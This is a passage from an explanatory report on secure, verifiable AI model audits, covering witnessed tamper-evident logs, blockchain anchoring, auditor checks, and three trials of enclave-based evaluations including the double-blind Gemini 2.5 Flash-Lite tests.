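A dishonest keeper can maintain two valid trees and show them to different parties, which is called a split view. It might show the auditor the log with a score of 85 and a regulator the log with 95. Both would receive properly signed tree heads, and every proof would verify against the version each was shown.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can get around their checks in this way, but their specification does not cover the remedy. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten forked logs. Neither their chain nor their tree detected any of the forks, although the tree had detected the changes to the last entry that the chain missed. Comparing the logs with hashes stored elsewhere revealed all ten forks.

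The auditor and the regulator can catch the keeper by comparing tree heads. If both heads list four entries but one has the top hash 51 and the other 61, the two signatures together prove that something is wrong. If the sizes differ, the auditor and the regulator can ask for a consistency proof, which the keeper can't supply. But readers of a log may not know about one another, or may compare their tree heads too late.

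Witnesses make the comparison routine:

1. The keeper sends each witness its new tree head, with a consistency proof from the last head that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, countersigns the new head and stores it in place of the old one.
3. Readers accept a tree head only if it has enough countersignatures.

A witness sees the log's sizes, times and hashes, but not its entries. An honest witness won't sign both versions of a split log, because no consistency proof connects them.

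The number of signatures a reader requires makes a large difference. Suppose there are n witnesses and the reader requires k signatures. The keeper then needs 2k signatures for its two versions. Each honest witness signs at most one version, while a dishonest one may sign both, so the keeper needs at least

2k − n

dishonest witnesses. If the reader requires two signatures out of three, a single dishonest witness is enough for a split view. Four out of five is much safer, because the keeper would need three dishonest witnesses, and the log can continue if one witness is offline.

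In an AI audit, the provider and the auditor should both be witnesses. Their interests differ, and neither can easily disown a tree head it has signed. But they might agree to hide an embarrassing result from the public, so the other three witnesses should have no stake in the outcome. Suitable candidates include a government AI institute that isn't conducting the audit, a university and another evaluation organisation. They should not share system administrators or depend on the same cloud account. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one of a log's auditors is incorruptible, and this assumption is more plausible for a mixed group.

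Some providers may worry that outside witnesses would learn about an unreleased model. The log can have a random name, so the witnesses don't need to know whose model is being tested.

### How often to sign

The keeper can still change an entry until a witnessed tree head covers it. The table shows how long that window is if the log grows by one entry per second:

| Time between tree heads | Entries that the keeper could still change | Tree heads in a two-week test |
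|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 1,209,600 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 20,160 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 336 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 14 |

Beshane built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro, so computing time is no reason to sign less often. But frequent signing requires the witnesses to be online, so once a minute is a reasonable default.

The parties should also require a tree head at certain events, such as the approval of the test code, the end of each run and the moment before the enclave releases any scores. The last is the most useful because a keeper usually wants to change a record only after learning the result. By then, witnesses will have signed a head that covers all the answers, so any change to them can be detected.

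Receipts can protect entries added between tree heads. A Certificate Transparency log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and anyone with that timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator. The keeper of an audit log can issue the enclave a similar receipt for every entry.

### Would a blockchain be better?

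Tlaie and Farrell recommend a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. They would use it to record model and data submissions, evaluation steps and results, though they acknowledge difficulties with scale and integration. They also argue that it would prevent anyone from secretly swapping the model, but this is overstated. A recorded hash would expose a later change to the model file, but the machine could still have run a different file.

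Agent Flight Recorder puts far less on the blockchain. It stores the log elsewhere and periodically publishes a 32-byte hash that covers the latest batch of entries, a step called anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five ways to secure a log and found that only a public blockchain works without the parties agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. This helps strangers, such as two companies whose AI agents have come into conflict. But a provider and an auditor already have a contract in which they can name their witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log (a public log with a Merkle tree) may be cheaper and simpler for parties with an agreed auditor.

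The cost of anchoring depends mainly on which blockchain the parties use. The paper measured the computing work for each anchor and projected fees from assumed prices. At those prices, a two-week test with one entry per second and an anchor every 100 entries would cost about $83,000 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. The same test would cost about $28 on a "layer-2" network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. A layer-2 network might well be cheaper than using witnesses, since each witness needs a small server and some staff time.

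Witnesses are usually faster than anchors because they can check and sign a tree head within seconds, while an anchor has to wait for the network to accept it. Many layer-2 networks also depend on a single operator to order transactions, and if that operator is offline, there is more time to tamper with the log.

Confidentiality is a stronger reason to prefer witnesses. An anchor reveals none of the log's contents, but its time and the sender's account remain public forever. A competitor that linked the account to a provider could see when and for how long the provider was testing an unreleased model. The log itself should never go on a public blockchain, even encrypted, because nobody could delete it after the dispute period.

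A blockchain also leaves some duties unassigned. Someone has to tell readers, outside the blockchain, which account belongs to the log. Someone also has to store the entries, because the anchor alone can't restore them, and notice if the operator delays its anchors. With witnesses, the parties can write these duties into a contract and replace a witness that neglects them. But a public blockchain may outlast some witnesses, and the provider and the auditor can't pressure the people who run it.

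The best arrangement for most audits is a witnessed log with one public anchor for the final tree head. The anchor would cost about $7 on Ethereum at the paper's prices, and it would expose a later rewrite even if all five witnesses took part. A neutral organisation could post the anchor from its own account to keep the provider's name out of the public record.

### Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

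Several recent systems apply these methods to the actions of AI agents. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which records what agents do on a user's own computer. PunkGo uses the same type of tree as Certificate Transparency.

| System | Measured overhead | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging; 512 bytes per event, against 272 | Actions that bypass the recorder; false entries after a break-in |
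| PunkGo | 0.7–1.3 milliseconds per action; about 400 actions per second; 448-byte inclusion proofs at 10,000 entries | An administrator who rebuilds the whole tree; a split view, unless two readers compare top hashes |
| Beshane's system | 97 milliseconds to seal 100,000 records; 4 microseconds to check an inclusion proof | A split view or a return to an older copy, unless an outside party keeps tree heads |

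The figures are medians, except for the 448-byte proof size. The times come from different computers and workloads, so they don't show which system is fastest. The abstract of *Agent Flight Recorder* describes the 48 microseconds as added time, but the detailed results give it as the total time. About one event in 100 took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the system was sealing a batch and signing its anchor.

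These delays are small compared with the seconds a model may take to answer a question. Large logs could be more of a problem for PunkGo because, although its proofs are short, the software loads every stored hash to create one. Creating a proof took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, and Zhang tried to test 100,000 entries but found it impractical. Loading only the necessary hashes should fix this.

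All three systems leave the log's operator with considerable power unless someone outside stores or compares the top hashes, so an audit that adopts one of them should add witnesses.

### The auditor's checks

During the test, the auditor should save every witnessed tree head and every receipt. It should also take the keeper's and witnesses' public keys from the signed contract, not from the log. Beshane's verification program enforces the same rule.

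| Check | What a failure could mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the keeper's signature on the final tree head and count the countersignatures | A witness was offline, or the keeper avoided it | Ask each witness directly for the last head it signed |
| Compare the tree heads that the provider, the auditor and the witnesses hold | The keeper showed a split view, or someone stole its key | Save both heads and find the last one that everybody shares |
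| Verify a consistency proof from each saved head to the next | Someone changed or removed earlier entries, or the software is faulty | Request the proof again and check it with a second program |
| Verify an inclusion proof for every receipt | The keeper dropped an entry after accepting it | Keep the receipt as evidence and look for the entry in other copies |
| Rebuild the tree from a complete copy of the log | The copy is damaged, or someone edited it | Compare it with another copy |
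| Check every authentication code in a forward-secure log | An intruder changed entries from before the break-in | Treat everything from the first bad code onwards as suspect |
| Look for long gaps between tree heads | The network failed, or the keeper was delaying | Ask for an explanation and compare that period with the second log |

If a check fails, the auditor should save the tree heads, proofs and replies before contacting the keeper. The cause could be as simple as an incomplete download. But a keeper with an intact log can always produce a valid proof, so a failure that persists through several attempts is serious.

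The tree also helps to find which entries changed. If the auditor and the keeper have copies of a million-entry log with different top hashes, they can compare the hashes of the left and right halves, then the two halves of whichever part differs, and so on. If only one entry has changed, they will find it in 20 steps. The witnessed tree head then shows which copy is the original, because only that copy will produce the top hash that the witnesses signed. The parties can restore the entry and keep the test result, but they still need to find out who changed the entry.

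If no good copy exists, the entries up to the last consistent tree head can still serve as evidence. The auditor should use a new enclave with new keys to repeat any questions recorded after that point. If the lost entries could have changed the overall verdict, the auditor should repeat the entire test with fresh questions, because anyone who tampered with the log would probably have removed the most important answers.

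The contract should specify who pays for the repeat. The keeper is a sensible default, since it had custody of the log and could have protected itself cheaply by giving the other parties encrypted copies.

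## Three trials of complete secure evaluations

Most evidence on secure evaluations concerns a single component, such as a memory chip or a log format. Between 2024 and 2026, three teams ran whole evaluations, from loading the model to releasing a result, inside secure enclaves.

### The 2024 pilot with GPT-2

OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. The trial used public stand-ins for confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, instead of one of its own, and AISI supplied five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio instead of a confidential test.

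Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the equipment. Each organisation set up a small group of servers that held its own files and mock versions of them. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an NVIDIA H100. The trial then had four stages:

1. A researcher studied the mock model and the mock data.
2. The researcher wrote the test code and submitted it with policies on what it could take in, what it could release and how it could run.
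3. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and the policies, and signed their approval. They could also check the enclave's attestation.
4. The enclave received the real files over an encrypted connection, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the result. People spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on what to run. The team did not publish a score, and one based on five rows of data would have meant little.

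A real audit would probably take much longer to approve. GPT-2 was already public, so lawyers had no reason to worry about a leak, and the reviewers could see the model's whole architecture. The team planned to assess how long each organisation took to get permission for the pilot, but the published times cover only the call.

Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so the participants had to trust both companies' verdicts or run their own verifier. Both sides received a shared log of every action in the project, but the team did not report any attempt to tamper with it.

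Participants found the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. That would be good for most readers of a result, but the auditor would still need to see who signed the attestation and which software it covered, because an icon could hide a weakness in either.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published the second trial in June 2025. They wanted to connect an audit result to the answers that ordinary users later receive. Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model with eight billion parameters, in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines on Amazon's cloud and had no GPU. One research team played every role and used public benchmarks, so the trial tested the technology but not the negotiation between two organisations.

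The design has three protocols, called prepare, audit and inference. Each runs in a new enclave, for which the parties encrypt their files.

The prepare protocol is for models that are too large for the audit enclave. The provider uploads the full model, M, and the enclave compresses it into a smaller version, M_q. The enclave then hashes both versions and signs a statement that links the hashes:

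M → M_q.

In the audit protocol, the provider uploads M_q, and the auditor uploads its code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single overall result, R. A second statement links the model and the test to the result:

(M_q, test) → R.

Both statements go into a public log. In the inference protocol, a new enclave downloads them and includes them in its own attestation. The provider loads M, and the enclave shuts down if the hash of M doesn't match the log. When a user sends a prompt, p, the enclave returns the answer, x, with a third statement:

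(M, p) → (x, R).

The user can then trace the answer to the full model, then to the compressed version, and then to the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer can show a regulator that it came from a model with a good score.

In the audit protocol as printed, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but publishes the result, R, without signing it. Anyone who could alter the published message could replace R with a better score, and the signature would still verify. The accompanying text describes R as part of the signed statement, so this may be an error in the listing. Adding R to the signed data would fix it.

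The protocol prevents the provider from secretly repeating the audit until it gets a good score, because the auditor has to encrypt its files again for each new enclave. This is useful because scores vary by chance. The same compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on one benchmark in three set-ups, a difference that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling.

### Scores and costs in the Cambridge trial

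The team used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summarising news articles and ToxicChat for toxic answers. They compared the enclave with two ordinary processor set-ups and a GPU running the uncompressed model.

| Measure | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | L40S GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
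| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor ($2.61 / $0.12). For the enclave, the calculation is

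$5.80 / $0.12 ≈ 48.

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because the team had to rent a larger machine and leave some of its cores and memory outside the enclave. The rest of the added cost came from the lack of a GPU. A GPU enclave would avoid most of this cost, and Schnabl and colleagues expected its overhead to be as low as fivefold. Later measurements on confidential GPUs suggest that even this estimate was too high.

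The costs are small in absolute terms. A test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $29 in the enclave and take about three days. The GPU would take 41 minutes and cost 60 cents. Three days may be acceptable for a short list of questions, but a larger model or a long agent test would be impractical at this speed.

The scores also show the risk of auditing a compressed model instead of the full one. Accuracy on MMLU was 7.5 percentage points lower in the enclave than on the GPU. Much of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, since the enclave's score rises to 57.4% when those answers are excluded. The set-ups also allowed different lengths of text, so compression isn't the only possible cause.

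The toxicity test rates of 2.4% and 2.6% correspond to 12 and 13 answers out of 500, a sample too small to show whether compression affects safety. The signed link between M and M_q proves that M_q was compressed from M, but not that the two models behave alike. An auditor should therefore repeat the most important safety questions on the full model.

The trial also relied heavily on AWS, which supplied the enclave technology, ran the cloud and signed the attestations. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone must trust AWS as the hardware vendor. They also leave unresolved the risk that users could copy a model's abilities by sending it many prompts. They measured the model's speed and scores but did not test an attack on the public log.

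### The double-blind evaluations of Gemini

Neither earlier trial protected real secrets, and OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 pilot missed this central goal. The Gemini evaluations of summer 2026 achieved it, protecting one party's proprietary model and the other's unpublished prompts.

AVERI ran the first of the two evaluations, using the reserve prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own private prompts, which were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Google announced both evaluations on 27 August, the day the paper by Trask and colleagues came out.

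The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google called it the fastest and cheapest of the 2.5 family, and that it had been generally available since July 2025. A leak would therefore have hurt Google less than a leak of an unreleased frontier model. The equipment also revealed a little about the model's size. If its uncompressed weights use two bytes per parameter and fit on the single 80 GB GPU, it has at most 40 billion parameters.

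Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The provider gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor gathers its prompts and test code, and both confirm that they want to proceed.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is that it can switch the enclave off.
3. Both parties ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test. This step is optional.
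5. Both upload their real files and code, with secret passages redacted.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with a signed statement that the redacted passages use only permitted operations. It then sends its approval to the enclave.
7. The enclave runs the code after both approvals and sends the result to whichever party they chose.

The secrets enter the enclave at step 5, before the parties approve each other's code at step 6. PySyft has to keep that code from running until they do, so it is part of the trusted computing base, and a bug in it could expose both sides. The parties therefore need to check PySyft itself at step 3, before they upload anything.

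### What the participants published

Only AVERI could decrypt its prompts and the model's answers, and its staff graded the answers. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Neither the paper nor the announcement by Isaac and colleagues includes a score for Gemini, the number of prompts or the running time. OpenMined's account also omits the number of prompts and the running time. MINT Research, which also read AVERI's own report, confirms that no score became public.

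The paper's figure for computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from NVIDIA's 2023 post and cannot replace timings from the trial itself.

Keeping the detailed findings confidential is reasonable, because they could help people get dangerous answers from the model. The number of prompts and the hours of computing are much less sensitive, and publishing them would have let other auditors estimate what such a test costs.

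The published accounts also come almost entirely from the participants. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined received early funding from Google. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said AVERI took no compensation for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from several, including Google DeepMind. An independent team should repeat the exercise, though none of this suggests that the results are false.

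### When the model's owner runs the cloud

Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the enclave's guarantees would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. A user can often assume that the two companies have little reason to do so. That assumption is weaker here because Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so it ran the machines that held AVERI's prompts, which had to stay hidden from it.

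The paper openly admits three gaps, and Google's double role makes each of them more serious.

The first is the proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect or allowlist. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it. The model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that the uninspected code had no other way to send data out.

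Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce it. AVERI could check that the enclave had loaded the version Google published, but not that this version matched the source code.

The most serious gap is that Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. An auditor who relied only on those services would have no protection against a false report from Google. Google would not need help from Intel or NVIDIA to deceive that auditor, so the argument about two colluding companies no longer applies.

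There is no sign that Google tried to read the prompts. The trial shows that the prompts never had to pass through Google's ordinary systems in readable form, which protects very well against accidental exposure but less well against a deliberate effort by the company to read them. The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim by Isaac and colleagues that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

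The easiest improvement would be for the auditor to obtain the original reports from the Intel and NVIDIA chips and check them itself. Google could also let outsiders reproduce the operating system without Google's signatures, which it would add afterwards. Moving the evaluation to another company's cloud would separate the roles most clearly, but Google would have to trust a competitor's machines with its model weights. A provider might accept that for an older model but not for its newest one.

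The paper does not describe a published commitment to the weights, so outsiders have to take Google's word that the enclave held the same model that customers use. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was already public, AVERI could have checked this by sending harmless prompts to both versions and comparing the answers statistically. The paper also doesn't describe a tamper-evident log, so the parties would have to rely on their own records if they later disagreed about what happened.

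### People take longer than the computers

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review, not computation. The 2024 pilot supports this, since computation took up only about 4% of the call. The 2026 paper doesn't report how many hours the legal work or code review took, so its conclusion is based on the participants' experience.

The conclusion is plausible for a small model on one GPU. It may not hold when a model needs many servers or when an auditor wants to study the model's internals, since studying internals was much slower in the GLM-5.1 experiment. Computing was clearly the larger problem in the Cambridge trial, where a single team did not have to negotiate with anyone.

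Coordination should take less work with repetition. Singapore's institute could presumably reuse much of the software and some of the review from AVERI's evaluation. If the participants published the staff hours for both, other organisations could see how much of the work would not need repeating. A standard contract and a library of code that several providers had already approved would probably save more time than faster chips.

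The table below rates what each trial established, assuming the chips worked as designed. "Proved" means the trial demonstrated the claim. "Partly proved" means the evidence has a significant gap, and "trusted" means outsiders have to take a participant's word for it.

| Claim | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits | Gemini evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stayed hidden from the auditor | Partly proved: the method worked, but the model was public | Partly proved: the model was public and one team played both sides | Proved: Google approved the code and ran the machines |
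| The test stayed hidden from the provider | Partly proved: the dataset was public | Partly proved: the benchmarks were public | Partly proved: some code was uninspected, and Google verified the attestation |
| The enclave ran the approved software | Partly proved: Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the reports | Proved, for anyone who trusts AWS | Partly proved: outsiders can't reproduce the operating system |
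| The named model took the test | Trusted: no published hash of the weights | Proved for the compressed model | Trusted: no published hash of the weights |
| The reported result came from that test | Not tested: no published score | Partly proved: the printed protocol leaves the result unsigned | Trusted: AVERI graded the answers and published no score |
| Users receive the audited model | Not tested | Partly proved: users get the full model, but the audit covered the compressed one | Trusted |
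| Nobody could change the record unnoticed | Trusted: a shared log, with no reported tampering test | Partly proved: a public log in the design, with no reported attack on it | Trusted: no tamper-evident log described |
| The method is fast enough | Partly proved: 71 seconds for five rows | Partly proved: practical only for small tests | Trusted: no published timings |
| Two organisations can agree to risk real secrets | Not tested: they agreed, but only on public files | Not tested | Proved in two evaluations |
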